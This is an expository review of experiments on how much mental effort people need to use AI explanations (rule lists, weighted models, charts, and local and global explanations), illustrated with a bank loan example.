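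Element interactivity roughly predicts the difference between lines and concepts. A reader can skip a line that doesn't apply to the alien, but people in the experiments on concepts had to work out every concept and combine the results to reach the answer.

The researchers expected names to save time, but names slowed people down. A bank could define "overstretched" as having a missed payment and debt above 40% of income, and then write "We refuse overstretched applicants." Ana would have to find the definition and check it against her own details. Lage and colleagues suggest that names may also make a list harder to scan. Another possible reason is that a name saves working memory only once people know what it stands for, and with a new alien in every question, nobody had time to learn the names. A loan officer who uses "overstretched" every day might well find it quicker than the two conditions.

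The type of question mattered more than the length of the list. In the experiment on length, people took 14 seconds longer to answer the counterfactual question than the forward simulation question for meals and 21 seconds longer for medicines, more than eight extra lines would add. The odds of a correct answer were also only about a fifth to a quarter as high. People probably had to go through the rules twice, once for the original facts and once for the changed ones. Ana would have the same extra work if she used a list of rules to find out whether paying off part of her debt would get her the loan.

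None of the changes to the rule list had a significant effect on accuracy. The participants seem to have dealt with harder lists by taking more time, as the instructions encouraged. In pilot studies with time limits, people made many more mistakes. A long explanation may therefore only slow people down when they can take their time at home, but cause errors when they have to read it quickly, such as at a bank counter.

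People also rated longer lists as harder to use, by about 0.05 points per line and 0.2 points per concept on a five-point scale. These ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because participants were paid the same however long they took and so had a reason to dislike anything slow. The times probably understate the effort for an ordinary reader, because the analysis excludes more than half of the recruits, mostly for failing the practice questions, and the rest saw coloured conditions and a layout that had worked best in the pilot studies.

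### More features and visible weights

Rule lists involve no arithmetic, unlike models that multiply each feature by a weight and add the results. In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published experiments with 3,800 people on these weighted models. The models estimated apartment prices from two or eight features, and participants saw either the weights or only the inputs and the output.

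As expected, people predicted the model's output best when it had two features and visible weights. Lage and colleagues note that in a 2017 version of the work, models with more features or hidden weights were harder to predict even after many examples. But people who could see the weights were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload. Someone focused on a column of numbers may not consider whether the apartment is unusual.

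These experiments distinguish between reproducing a model's calculation and noticing its mistakes, both of which a bank might want an explanation to help with. A loan officer who can reproduce the calculation understands something about the model, but may be less alert to cases where it is wrong about an applicant. Measures of effort would not reveal this, because the officer can miss the mistake without feeling overloaded.

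A shorter explanation isn't always better for understanding either. Lage and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Todd Kulesza and colleagues, in which complete explanations were important for helping users of a recommendation system build an accurate mental model, their own picture of how the system works. Cutting an explanation from eight features to two makes it easier to apply, but if the model uses all eight, the reader gets an oversimplified picture of it.

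### Counting the chunks in a chart

Many explanations are charts, which have no lines of text to count. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to count the chunks in a chart and to build explanations that balance this count against accuracy.

COGAM, short for Cognitive-GAM, combines two kinds of model. A generalized additive model, or GAM, has a curve for each feature, and its output for a particular case is the sum of the curves' heights at that case's values. For house prices, one curve might show how much the price rises or falls with the number of rooms. A sparse linear model drops the less important features and gives each of the others a single weight, so its chart needs only one bar per feature. It is easier to read than a GAM but usually less accurate. COGAM can show a feature as a curve, reduce it to a weight or leave it out. It displays the weights as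 "lollipops", which are dots on sticks, and each dot's distance from the axis shows the size of the weight. The chart is a global explanation because the same curves and weights apply to every house.

The first step is to count the chunks. Earlier research had found that people take longer to read a line that changes direction more often. Abdul and colleagues therefore divide each curve at its peaks and troughs, so that a curve with one peak and one trough has three segments. The estimated load L of a whole chart is

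$$L = C + \alpha S + \beta B$$

where C is the number of curve segments, S the number of graphs that show a straight line and B the number of lollipops. The constants α and β express how much a straight line and a lollipop cost compared with one curve segment. Features that the chart leaves out add nothing.

The second step is to find α and β from reading times. The researchers showed 305 people one of 27 charts with 4, 8 or 12 features and different mixtures of curves, lines and lollipops. Participants had to memorize the chart, since they would later have to redraw parts of it. The time t they spent on it fitted this equation, where K is the number of curves and the dots stand for a constant, the person's age and how well they remembered the chart:

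$$\log t = 0.385K - 0.073C + 0.071S + 0.049B + \dots$$

The second coefficient is negative, so for a given number of curves, the equation gives a shorter time when the curves have more segments. The counting rule assumes the opposite. We can't tell from the data which is right, because the number of segments rose almost in step with the number of curves, at about 3.4 segments per curve. Abdul and colleagues used this ratio to merge the two terms into a single term of 0.039 per segment. The experiment shows that more curves take longer to read, but not that each extra bend adds to the time.

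Dividing the figure for a straight line, 0.071, by the figure for a curve segment, 0.039, gives an α of about 1.8. The same calculation for a lollipop gives a β of about 1.2. The published β is 0.686, which is the result of dividing by the figure for a straight line instead. The mistake matters when a chart has many lollipops. A chart with four lollipops and two curves of three segments each should have a load of 6 + 4 × 1.2 = 10.8, but the published β gives 8.7.

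The equation accounts for about a third of the variation in the logarithm of reading time, even with age and memory included. It is better suited to ranking charts than to predicting how long a particular person will need.

The third step is to search for a good compromise between load and accuracy. A program fits many versions of the model, dropping the features that help least in predicting the price and using weights for those whose relationship to the price is closest to a straight line. It smooths the remaining curves by penalizing bends. Each version gets a score for load and a score for accuracy on houses that the program did not use for fitting, and a developer can choose the most accurate version below a given load. For house prices in Boston, some mixed versions were as accurate as the full GAM with about the load of the linear model. For another of the four data sets, reducing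 the load also reduced accuracy.

Abdul and colleagues then tested three charts of the Boston model with nearly 400 people. The full GAM took longest to read, and people redrew it less accurately from memory. The mixed chart did about as well as the linear one on both measures. Participants then saw their chart again and worked out how much the price would change if a feature changed. On this task, however, people made the smallest errors with the GAM, followed by the mixed chart and then the linear one. They could compare two heights on a curve but had to multiply when given a weight, and some found negative weights confusing.

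Judged by reading time alone, the linear chart was at least as good as the others. People rated the effort similarly for all three charts, averaging 5.8 out of 7. The researchers think this may be because people found all the charts demanding and had no other chart to compare theirs with.

The participants were also better at reading charts than most people. Of the 1,858 who began the main study, about four in five scored below 80% on a test of reading line and bar charts. Abdul and colleagues conclude that most lay users would struggle to interpret such explanations and may need simpler ones, perhaps in words.

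### Tables, rules and sentences

In 2011, Johan Huysmans and colleagues compared decision tables, decision trees and lists of rules as ways of presenting a model's rules. Participants used them to answer questions about credit applications. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables, and most preferred them. They gave fewer correct answers when the tables, trees and lists were larger. In the alien experiments, by contrast, longer lists slowed participants down but did not make them less accurate.

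A 2025 experiment compared the three local formats from the toy loan model: rules, counterfactual explanations and feature attribution. With help from a neural network, 280 participants judged how likely defendants were to reoffend or patients were to be obese. Each participant saw one format, as a chart or as text, or no explanation. For each of four cases, they picked from a list the features they thought the network had used. The researchers compared these choices with the features in the explanation.

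Rules did best on the obesity task, where typically 90% of the features that people picked were in the explanation. The figure was above 50% for attribution and about 30% for counterfactuals, which was no better than with no explanation. Counterfactuals scored low partly because any feature missing from the explanation counted as a mistake, even if the model had used it. Suppose Ana reads that she would have got the loan with debt at 40% of her income, and then has to list the features behind her refusal. If she picks her missed payment as well as her debt, she is right about the model, but the missed payment would count as a mistake in this test. The result does show that people fill the gaps in a short explanation with their own assumptions.

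Whether charts or text worked better depended on the technique. On the obesity task, people given rules or attributions found more of the relevant features with text than with a chart, while people given counterfactuals found more with a chart. Neither the technique nor the presentation significantly affected how long they took, but with only 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. People's ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with how well they identified the features.

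Format made even less difference in *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), where 213 people adjusted a simulated machine for boiling eggs. An optimization program suggested values for all the settings, such as the egg's mass, its starting temperature and the altitude. Some values were slightly wrong, and participants had up to five attempts to get a perfect soft-boiled egg. They first cooked three eggs with only the suggested values. For three more eggs, they also had a bar chart, rules or sentences explaining which settings to leave alone and which to adjust.

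The share of perfect eggs rose from 29% to 54%. Mental demand on the NASA-TLX scale fell with all three formats, by about 6 points on average, but the overall NASA-TLX score did not change significantly. The three formats did not differ significantly in success, number of attempts or understanding. Although the explanations gave people more to read, they evidently saved more effort than it took to read them.

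The drop in mental demand is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the eggs without explanations always came first, so people had more practice by the time they saw an explanation. The researchers varied the eggs to limit this, but practice with the controls would help with any egg. Second, the explanations showed people where to look for the answer, which made the task easier. An explanation of a loan refusal helps Ana in this way only if it shows her what to change.

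Format had a clear effect on the credit questions but not on the egg task. One possible reason is that each egg came with only a few short pieces of advice, which are easy to find in a chart, a rule or a sentence. With a large set of credit rules, most of the work is finding the right one, so a good layout can save a lot of searching. Another possible reason is that the three egg formats were meant to give the same information, while a counterfactual and an attribution give different information.

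Charts of the same attribution can also differ in content. Collaris, Liang and colleagues point out in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (2026) that SHAP's more advanced charts show information that a plain bar chart does not, such as how the features' contributions add up, and that this may make them less simple. Comparing them with a bar chart therefore tests the combined effect of the extra information and the effort of reading it.

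### Familiar and unfamiliar material

How hard an explanation is to understand can depend on what the reader already knows. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, isolated this effect by showing the same people familiar and unfamiliar images. Their 96 participants, native English speakers from the United States, Britain and Ireland, looked at handwritten digits that a neural network had classified. Half of the images showed ordinary digits such as 3 and 5, and half showed digits in the script of Kannada, an Indian language. Before each set, participants saw a standard version of every digit in it.

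Each classification came with a local explanation consisting of three similar images from the network's training data. Participants rated whether the network was right and how helpful the examples were. The network misclassified 9 of the 21 images in each set, far more than in normal use, because the researchers deliberately included many mistakes.

| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
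| Time when the network was right | 11.5 seconds | 13.3 seconds |
| Time when the network was wrong | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |
| Correct classifications that people recognized | almost 100% | 90% |
| Mistakes that people recognized | 77% | 43% |

When the network was right, people took a little longer on the unfamiliar Kannada digits but still recognized most of the correct answers. When it was wrong, they spent the same time on both scripts but noticed far fewer of the mistakes in Kannada. They could see that an image resembled the examples, but they didn't know how much a digit can vary before it becomes a different one.

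From response times alone, mistakes would have seemed equally easy to judge in both scripts. People's own ratings were also little help, since they gave the explanations for the Kannada mistakes 3.7 out of 5, slightly above the 3.5 they gave for mistakes with familiar digits. Ford and Keane included examples with every image, so we can't tell from their results whether the examples made the judgements easier or harder. But the experiment shows that a display of fixed length, format and scope can work much less well when the subject is unfamiliar.

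Similarly, a loan officer who has seen many borrowers is better able than Ana to notice when the model has given too much weight to her debt.

### A long local explanation and a short global one

In Lage and colleagues' experiments, one new concept took about as much time as five or six extra lines. That ratio gives a rough idea of when a global explanation could be quicker to read than a local one. Suppose the bank sends Ana a page of Shapley values. To understand it, she needs at least two new concepts, the reference applicant and the contribution of a feature. At the rates for the alien rules, these would take her about 12 seconds, as long as ten or more extra lines of plain rules. The whole toy model has only three rules, so she could easily read them all in less time than the local explanation, even though two of them have nothing to do with her refusal.

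This calculation is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how long it takes to learn what a Shapley value is, and it may well take more than six seconds per idea. The calculation also assumes that the global explanation uses familiar words and that Ana can check each rule separately. A page of feature-effect curves would lose the advantage, as would a rule list full of names the bank had invented.

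A local explanation can be long without being difficult if its parts are independent and the reader can stop early. The bank's first sentence could give the rule under which Ana was refused, and a page about the appeal process could follow without making the reason much harder to find. If the explanation is very short, Ana may fill the gaps with guesses, as people did with counterfactuals, or have to do the arithmetic herself, as they did with the linear chart of house prices.

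The alien results imply that a loan officer would spend about 15 minutes more on 100 applicants if each came with a separate ten-line rule list instead of a two-line one. The experiments could not measure how much time the officer would save by learning a single global list, because participants got new rules with every question, as an officer would with a new local explanation for each applicant.

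## Experiments comparing the effort of local and global explanations

Few researchers have measured how much effort people need for local and global explanations of the same model. While preparing an experiment in 2023, Herm searched five research databases and found only 17 relevant publications among 2,814 results. Five of these publications reported experiments, most of which compared one kind of explanation with no explanation. In the 2023 experiment, Herm asked people how much effort different types of explanation took. Other researchers have tested what readers learned from local and global explanations, asked which they preferred, or tracked their eye movements.

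### Five explanations of chest X-rays

Herm recruited 271 medical students and analysed the answers of 246. Most knew little about machine learning; 95 had no experience with AI and 112 had less than two years. Each student judged from six chest X-rays whether the patients had COVID-19. One X-ray came without an explanation, and the other five each came with a different type of explanation of a neural network that had classified 96% of its validation images correctly. After each X-ray, the students rated their mental effort from 1 to 7.

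In terms of the loan model, the types were:

- "Why": the parts of the input that mattered, such as Ana's missed payment and her debt.
- "Why-not": why the model did not give another output, such as approval.
- "How-to": a counterfactual, such as a lower debt that would have got Ana the loan.
- "What-else": similar cases with similar outputs, such as other refused applicants.
- "How": a general description of how the model works, such as the three rules.

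| Explanation | Scope, according to Herm | Median effort | Correct answers | Average time | Efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 6 | 49% | 72.6 seconds | −0.34 |
| How | Global | 5 | 55% | 51.7 seconds | −0.15 |
| What-else | Global | 4 | 68% | 60.1 seconds | −0.08 |
| How-to | Local | 5 | 65% | 49.8 seconds | −0.11 |
| Why-not | Local | 3 | 81% | 38.9 seconds | 0.23 |
| Why | Local | 2 | 87% | 34.5 seconds | 0.34 |

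Efficiency combines accuracy, speed and effort, and a higher score is better. The "why" explanation scored best on every measure, with "why-not" close behind. The general description did only a little better than no explanation.

### Why the X-rays favoured local explanations

The students could not diagnose these X-rays on their own. Without an explanation, 120 of the 246 were right, about as many as if they had guessed. With the general description, 134 were right, and guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. To use a general description, a student has to find the relevant signs in the image, which takes the skill that these students lacked.

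The effort ratings covered the whole task, including the diagnosis. The median was highest without an explanation, when there was nothing extra to read, so much of the effort must have come from the X-ray itself. The "why" explanation may have lowered the rating mainly by making the diagnosis easier. A loan officer with the three rules would have an easier task than the students, because the applicant's debt and income are in the file and take no special training to find. The gap in effort between local and global explanations could therefore be much smaller at the bank. Ana isn't making a decision, so for her only the effort of reading and understanding the explanation counts.

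The explanations also differed in how much they revealed about the answer. On the "why" screen, a grey area with a black border marked the part of the X-ray that influenced the network's diagnosis. The text beside it did not state that diagnosis, but the mark narrowed the search and its position may have been a hint. A "why-not" explanation, as Herm defines it, describes why the network did not give a particular output. With only two possible diagnoses, ruling out one reveals the other. But 47 students got this X-ray wrong, so either the explanation was less revealing than its definition implies or some students did not follow the network's diagnosis. A general description reveals nothing about the individual patient. Showing the network's diagnosis on every screen would have made the comparison fairer, because the explanations would then have differed only in the reasons they gave.

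Each type of explanation also had only two X-rays, one of an infected patient and one of a healthy patient, and each student saw one of them. A physician checked that the tasks were equally difficult, but an unusually clear image could still have improved the results for one type.

Scope alone can't explain the results, because the counterfactual was local and students rated it as demanding as the general description. Herm suspects that the complexity of the task was the cause and that counterfactuals might do better with fewer features or image segments. A counterfactual about a loan can be a single figure, while one about an X-ray changes a picture. In line with this, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), an experiment with loan applications, found that counterfactuals reduced cognitive load when the model's prediction was correct.

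Some other researchers count similar examples as local explanations. By that definition, Herm tested four types of local explanation, with median ratings from 2 to 5, and one type of global explanation, with a median of 5. The evidence on global explanations would then come from one type, tested with two X-rays.

The ratings also have weaknesses. Each comes from a single question, and on the sample screen in Herm's paper, the third and fifth points of the scale are both labelled "somewhat low". If the students saw the same labels, the two medians of 5 are hard to interpret.

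Herm compared each explanation with the baseline using a test meant for separate groups of people, although every student saw all six conditions. This mistake usually makes real differences harder to detect, so it probably didn't create the results. A second test, which accounted for repeated ratings, found that effort differed among the five types. But that test can't identify which types differed, and Herm reports no separate comparison of "why" with "how".

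### One rule or all the rules of a decision tree

In another experiment, participants saw the model's prediction with every explanation. For *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023), Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues used health records from Busselton, Australia, to build decision trees that predicted whether a person would develop coronary heart disease within ten years. They then turned the trees into text.

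In one example, the model classifies a Mr Bender as high risk. The local explanation gives the rule that applies to him: his weight is unhealthy for his height and he drinks more than 124.5 ml of alcohol a day, even if he isn't a heavy smoker and his cholesterol isn't high. The global explanation lists all four rules that lead to a high risk and adds that Mr Bender meets the fourth. Because the global explanation contains the local one, the experiment tested the effect of also giving people the other three rules.

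The researchers analysed the answers of 49 people, about four in five of them aged 30 or under. Each person saw one local and one global explanation from small, "easy" trees, and one of each from larger, "hard" trees. Before reading each explanation, they ticked which of 11 features they expected to influence the prediction for the patient. Afterwards they ticked the features again and rated the explanation. The error score is the share of the 11 features that a person wrongly ticked or wrongly left out.

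The closest measure to mental effort in this experiment is wordiness, which is how strongly participants agreed that an explanation was long and used more words than it needed. They did not rate mental effort itself. The ratings in the table run from 0 to 1.

| | Local, easy | Global, easy | Local, hard | Global, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rated completeness | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
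| Rated understanding | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Rated wordiness | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Error score | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Features in the correct answer | 4 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Share of those features that people missed | 16% | 25% | 27% | 41% |

People found the global explanations wordier than the local ones and made more than twice as many errors with them. Both differences were statistically significant. Ratings of completeness and understanding did not differ significantly.

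### How the scoring widened the gap

The error scores exaggerate the disadvantage of global explanations, partly because people had to name every feature in the tree for a global explanation but only the features in one rule for a local one. The last two rows of the table adjust for this, using the study's counts of the features people missed and assuming that at least one person missed each correct feature. Global explanations still do worse on trees of similar difficulty, but by less than the error scores suggest. The difficulty of the tree also mattered, since people missed about as many of the features in the hard local explanation as in the easy global one.

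The question did not match the scoring either. Participants were supposed to tick the features that influenced the prediction for one patient, but with a global explanation the researchers counted features from all the rules as correct. Suppose Ana read the bank's three rules and correctly ticked her missed payment and her debt as the reasons for her refusal. This scoring would mark her wrong on the other four of the six features, an error of 0.67.

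The researchers added to the problem by counting sex as a correct answer, apparently because it appeared in the heading of the explanation. Each tree covered only women or only men, so sex could not affect its predictions. With the easy trees, 22 people lost a point for leaving sex out after a global explanation, and 8 did after a local one.

The trees also came from different groups of patients and involved different medical terms. The easy local explanation seems to have required no cholesterol measures, while the easy global one required two, including HDL cholesterol, which 37 of the 49 people left out. Sivaprasad and colleagues attribute many of the errors to confusion between types of cholesterol, perhaps because people read carelessly or did not know the terms. The hard explanations used "even if" to introduce features that seemed to contradict the prediction, and about half or more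 of the participants left these features out. Someone who reads that a man is at high risk even if he isn't a heavy smoker could easily conclude that smoking made no difference.

Global explanations may still be harder to understand. Participants had to read several rules and find the one that applied, and the extra features gave them more chances to make mistakes. But the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from the effort of understanding more rules and how much from the vocabulary or the scoring.

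### Preferences for longer explanations

The similar average ratings hide strong differences between people. Sivaprasad and colleagues used a clustering program to sort the participants by their ratings and scores, and found three groups:

- 11 people strongly preferred local explanations and rated them as more complete and understandable.
- 22 people rated global explanations highest, but had weaker preferences.
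- 16 people strongly preferred global explanations but criticized the way they were written.

All three groups made more errors with global explanations. Age, sex and employment did not explain the preferences, and the researchers suggest that people may differ in how they like to process information. The groups need testing in a new sample, because a clustering program will divide almost any set of ratings into the number of groups the user specifies. Some of the contrast between the groups is also inevitable, because the program used the ratings to form them.

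Many researchers expect beginners to prefer local explanations. *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Radensky, Downey and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of data scientists in which novices preferred local explanations and experts preferred global ones. In *Comparing User Perception of Explanations Developed with XAI Methods*, Aechtner, Cabrera and colleagues (2022) set out to test the same idea with a survey that compared LIME, SHAP and partial dependence plots. The partial dependence plots, which are global explanations, received the best ratings, so people evidently don't always find a global format off-putting. But people may have liked the plots for their appearance, since a curve looks very different from a LIME or SHAP chart. The survey also measured what people thought of the explanations, which is a poor substitute for measuring the effort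 of using them.

Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, tested descriptions of the data used to train a model. People preferred detailed descriptions to shorter ones, even though the detail increased their cognitive load. Hiding the detail until people asked for it did not noticeably reduce the load, but it made them feel that they had learned more.

### Adding detail to a local explanation

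If extra rules make an explanation harder to use, extra detail about one case might do the same. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested this with 28 health professionals, about 60% of them radiologists. They diagnosed ultrasound images of breast tissue, first alone and then with increasing amounts of help from an AI system:

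1. The system's diagnosis: healthy, benign or malignant.
2. The probability of each diagnosis as well.
3. A mark on the image showing where the system located a tumour.
4. Separate marks for areas of high and low confidence.

Participants diagnosed ten images at each level, then rated their mental demand and stress on five-point scales. Mental demand was 0.04, 0.18 and 0.11 points lower at the second, third and fourth levels than at the first, but none of these differences was significant. Stress was higher at all three levels than at the first, but only the increase of 0.39 points at the third level was significant (p = 0.015). This is weak evidence, since the researchers made six comparisons and one of them could easily look significant by chance.

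Rezaeian and colleagues' estimates give little support for the claim in their discussion that the most detailed level increased mental demand. Demand was only 0.07 points higher at the fourth level than at the third, and still lower than at the first. All participants also went through the levels in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the later ratings.

Every level concerned a single image, so the experiment doesn't compare local explanations with global ones. It suggests that local explanations can become more detailed without becoming much more demanding, at least for specialists. Herm's medical students reported far less effort with a mark on the X-ray, while these clinicians' ratings hardly changed when the system added one. The clinicians could already read such images, so they had less to gain. With only 28 clinicians, the experiment could have missed a modest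 change. Older participants reported lower mental demand than younger ones, which the researchers attribute to experience.

### Giving people both

A bank could also send Ana both the rule behind her refusal and a general description of the model. *When recommendations are explainable* (2026) compared this kind of combination with local explanations alone and global explanations alone. The 277 participants saw recommendations from an entertainment service, with explanations in plain text or with illustrations. A control group got no explanation. In the combined version, participants read that an algorithm had compared the film's features with the user's profile, and that the film was a 75% match.

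*Is explanation the cure?* (Wang, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, reports no evidence that either local or global explanations were better. People understood the system best with the combined version, both by their own account and on a test. The lack of evidence for a difference between local and global explanations fits the prediction from cognitive load theory that they should differ little when both are short. But each of the seven conditions had only about 40 people, so the experiment could have missed a small difference.

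Eye-tracking showed that people looked at the combined explanations for longer, and those who looked longer tended to understand more. The extra time seems to have helped, though it doesn't necessarily mean extra effort. Illustrations did not improve understanding, and the combined explanations increased trust in the system only when they were in plain text.

Non-experts may benefit less than these averages suggest. In a second experiment, with a news service, Wang found that combined explanations improved understanding mainly among people who knew more about AI, had better skills and viewed AI more positively. The explanation was the same length for everyone, so length alone can't explain why some people benefited more.

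Giving people both local and global explanations can also slow them down. Radensky and colleagues tested a service that recommends research papers. Its local explanations listed two to four terms that had led to a recommendation, while its global explanation listed the 80 terms most important to the user's recommendations overall. In a first study with 30 computer science researchers, those who had both felt better able to describe how the recommendations should change, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests. In a second study, also with 30 researchers, having both again seemed more useful for this purpose. However, the global explanation alone seemed more helpful than both for quickly identifying irrelevant recommendations and relevant papers that the service had missed.

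One possible reason is that the two explanations in the paper service were redundant. Both consisted of terms from the same model, so the researchers may have spent time checking terms that added little information. In the film experiment, the general and the specific sentence gave different information. The researchers were also experts in computing, and the stakes were low, so the result may not hold for people like Ana.

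### Where effort, time and errors disagree

Effort and time usually rise together, but not always. In Herm's experiment, the correlation between them was 0.45. Students took ten seconds longer with similar examples than with counterfactuals, yet rated the examples as less demanding. Element interactivity may explain this, since a student can compare an X-ray with one example at a time and keep little in mind. A counterfactual may be quicker to read but harder to think through. Herm also notes that times for the examples varied widely, possibly because some students grasped them at once while others struggled.

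Students who reported lower effort generally gave more correct answers. Herm reports a correlation of −0.86, but this appears to compare the seven points of the effort scale with the share of correct answers at each point, which leaves out most of the variation between individual students. The link between one student's effort and accuracy was probably much weaker. Students who reported extremely low effort were not the most accurate, and Herm suggests that people become careless when a task requires too little effort.

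Ratings of understanding can differ from errors because they measure different things. Sivaprasad and colleagues asked people whether they understood how the model would behave for another patient, then tested whether they could name the features it used. The average rating of understanding was 0.71 for the easy local explanation, which described only one path through the tree, and 0.72 for the global explanation, which covered every path to a high risk. Readers of the local explanation may have felt they understood how the model would behave for other patients because the text didn't mention the rules it left out.

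Mental demand can also fall while stress rises, as may have happened with the clinicians. Marking a suspected tumour reduces the area a radiologist has to search, but it also raises the possibility of missing a cancer that the system has found. Ana could react similarly to a short, clear letter about her debt, and a researcher who asked only about stress might blame the explanation for stress caused by the bad news.

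### The task and the number of cases

The kind of task may account for some of the conflicting results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that global explanations improved people's understanding in some studies but only added to their workload in others. The studies that found a benefit used tables of data, such as records for predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. The others used material such as text, where people could check the model's reasons themselves. This pattern rests on only four studies, but it makes sense. Someone can see whether a highlighted phrase is offensive without knowing how the model works in general, but a number in a loan file doesn't show how much weight the model gives it.

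Herm's result partly fits this pattern, because the global explanation did little for people looking at images. But the survey's reason for expecting little benefit is that people can easily check images for themselves, and the students could not. Loan decisions use tabular data, so global explanations could help the loan officer more than they helped the students.

Neither Herm nor Sivaprasad and colleagues let people reuse a global explanation. Each student saw the general description with one X-ray, and each heart-disease explanation came from a different tree. Participants therefore had to read about the whole model but could apply what they read to only one case. Ana also has only one case, but the loan officer has many. A fair comparison for the officer would add up the effort over many applicants, including some whom the officer had to judge without a new explanation.

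## Tests of whether users can predict the model on new cases

Bo and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind with house prices. Participants saw 30 houses, one at a time, and had to predict the model's price for each before seeing its explanation. This form of forward simulation tests what people have retained from earlier explanations. Participants would predict poorly if the explanations were pleasant to read but taught them nothing.

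The model was a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. It used a house's number of bathrooms, living area, building grade and age. Every explanation approximated the model with a weighted sum of these features plus a fixed amount called the adjustment. The sum appeared in a table based on the one Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used. The explanations differed in how many houses shared the same weights.

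### Four explanations of a house price

The global explanation uses one set of weights for every house:

$$\tilde{y} = \sum_{r} w_r x_r$$

Here ỹ is the explanation's estimate of the price the model predicts, x_r is the house's value for feature r, and w_r is that feature's weight. The adjustment is w₀, and x₀ is always 1.

The group-level explanation has separate weights for each group s of houses:

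$$\tilde{y} = \sum_{r} w_r^{(s)} x_r$$

A program chose a living area of 2,500 square feet as the dividing line because it gave the smallest error. A bathroom adds $16,000 to the price of a smaller house and $57,000 to the price of a larger one.

The incremental explanation gives the weights for the smaller houses, which are the majority, and then only the changes Δ for the larger ones:

$$\tilde{y} = \sum_{r} (w_r + d\,\Delta_r)\, x_r$$

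The switch d is 1 for a larger house and 0 for a smaller one. For example, every thousand square feet adds $95,000 to the price of a smaller house and $120,000 more than that to the price of a larger one. To find the weights, the program minimizes the squared gap between ỹ and the model's price, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of |Δ_r|. The penalty pushes small changes to zero, so the reader has fewer to learn.

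The local explanation, which Bo and colleagues produced with LIME, has new weights for each house j. They apply only to houses similar to j:

$$\tilde{y} = \sum_{r} w_r^{(j)} x_r$$

One of the houses had 1,500 square feet, 1¾ bathrooms and a grade of 6, and was 66 years old. Its local explanation starts from an adjustment of $396,000, subtracts $2,200 per bathroom, $18,000 per thousand square feet and $7,100 per grade point, and adds $190 per year of age. The result is close to the model's price of $336,000. But a reader who remembered these weights and applied them to a ten-year-old house with 3,000 square feet, three bathrooms and a grade of 9 would get about $273,000, less than the price of the smaller, older house.

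### The cost of remembering the weights

As with the loan officer's applicants, a global explanation requires n numbers, here including the adjustment, and local explanations of N houses require Nn. Separate sets of weights for k groups require kn numbers. The incremental explanation requires n numbers for the main group and at most n changes for each of the other k − 1 groups, so its total is at most kn and is lower if any change is zero.

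In this experiment, n was 5, k was 2 and N was 30. The table shows the totals and each explanation's fidelity, measured as the average gap between its estimate and the model's predicted price.

| Explanation | Numbers to remember | Average gap, all houses | Smaller houses | Larger houses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global | 5 | $68,400 | $54,300 | $107,000 |
| Group-level | 10 | $48,500 | $35,100 | $85,100 |
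| Incremental | 10 at most | $53,800 | $41,300 | $87,700 |
| Local | 150 | $32,400 | $26,900 | $47,000 |

The global explanation is the easiest to remember but the least faithful to the model, while local explanations are the most faithful but the hardest to remember. Bo and colleagues found the same order of fidelity when they explained models of heart disease and cars' fuel consumption.

The count assumes that people try to remember every weight, but nobody is likely to memorize 150 numbers. A reader of local explanations would more plausibly get a rough idea of what houses cost.

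### Predicting prices with and without the explanation

Bo and colleagues recruited participants online and gave each person one of the four types of explanation. For each house, participants first saw only its features and predicted the model's price. They then saw the explanation and predicted the price again. Finally, they saw the price the model had given. Half of the houses were larger ones, which the researchers treated as the unusual cases.

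Before the experiment, people had to show that they could interpret the weights; 160 passed and 336 failed. The results therefore describe only the people who passed, about a third of recruits, who worked for a median of 96 minutes.

With the explanation on the screen, people who had the global version were off by $145,100 on average when predicting the model's price estimate, compared with $66,000 for the other three groups combined. When participants had to rely on memory, the average errors rose to $270,100 and $172,600. The average house cost about $590,000, so even the better groups' error from memory was about 29% of that price.

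Once the explanations were removed, people who had learned from local explanations did worse on the larger houses than people who had learned from group-level or incremental ones. Across all houses, the three groups did not clearly differ. Local explanations thus helped people while they were visible, but prepared them less well for unusual cases.

People given global or incremental explanations took an average of 46.8 seconds to predict a price from memory, and the others took 55.7 seconds. The global and incremental groups were equally fast, but the global group was inaccurate, while the incremental group was as accurate as people given group-level explanations. Incremental explanations were therefore the best compromise between speed and accuracy in this experiment.

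None of this was visible in people's own ratings. They found all four types about equally helpful and the task about equally easy.

### Why the global explanation did badly

This comparison of scope is fairer than the ones with X-rays and heart disease because the layout, features and arithmetic were nearly the same in all four conditions. But fidelity still varied with scope, which could account for some of the difference in accuracy.

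A rough calculation suggests that low fidelity explains perhaps a third of the $79,100 difference between the groups. Half of the houses in the experiment were larger ones, so going by the gaps in the table, someone who copied the global explanation's estimate would have missed the model's price by about $81,000 on average. For the other three types of explanation, copying would have given an average error of about $54,000. The rest of the difference arose because people with the global explanation moved away from its estimate and made their predictions worse. They may have seen from the model's actual prices that the estimate was often wrong, without being able to tell whether to adjust it up or down.

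The choice of data also put the global explanation at a disadvantage. Bo and colleagues chose not to use the New York apartment prices from Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, because a single weighted sum predicted those prices very accurately. They wanted data that needed a more complicated model, which they consider more realistic. The result could be quite different for a model that a short global explanation describes exactly, such as the bank's three rules.

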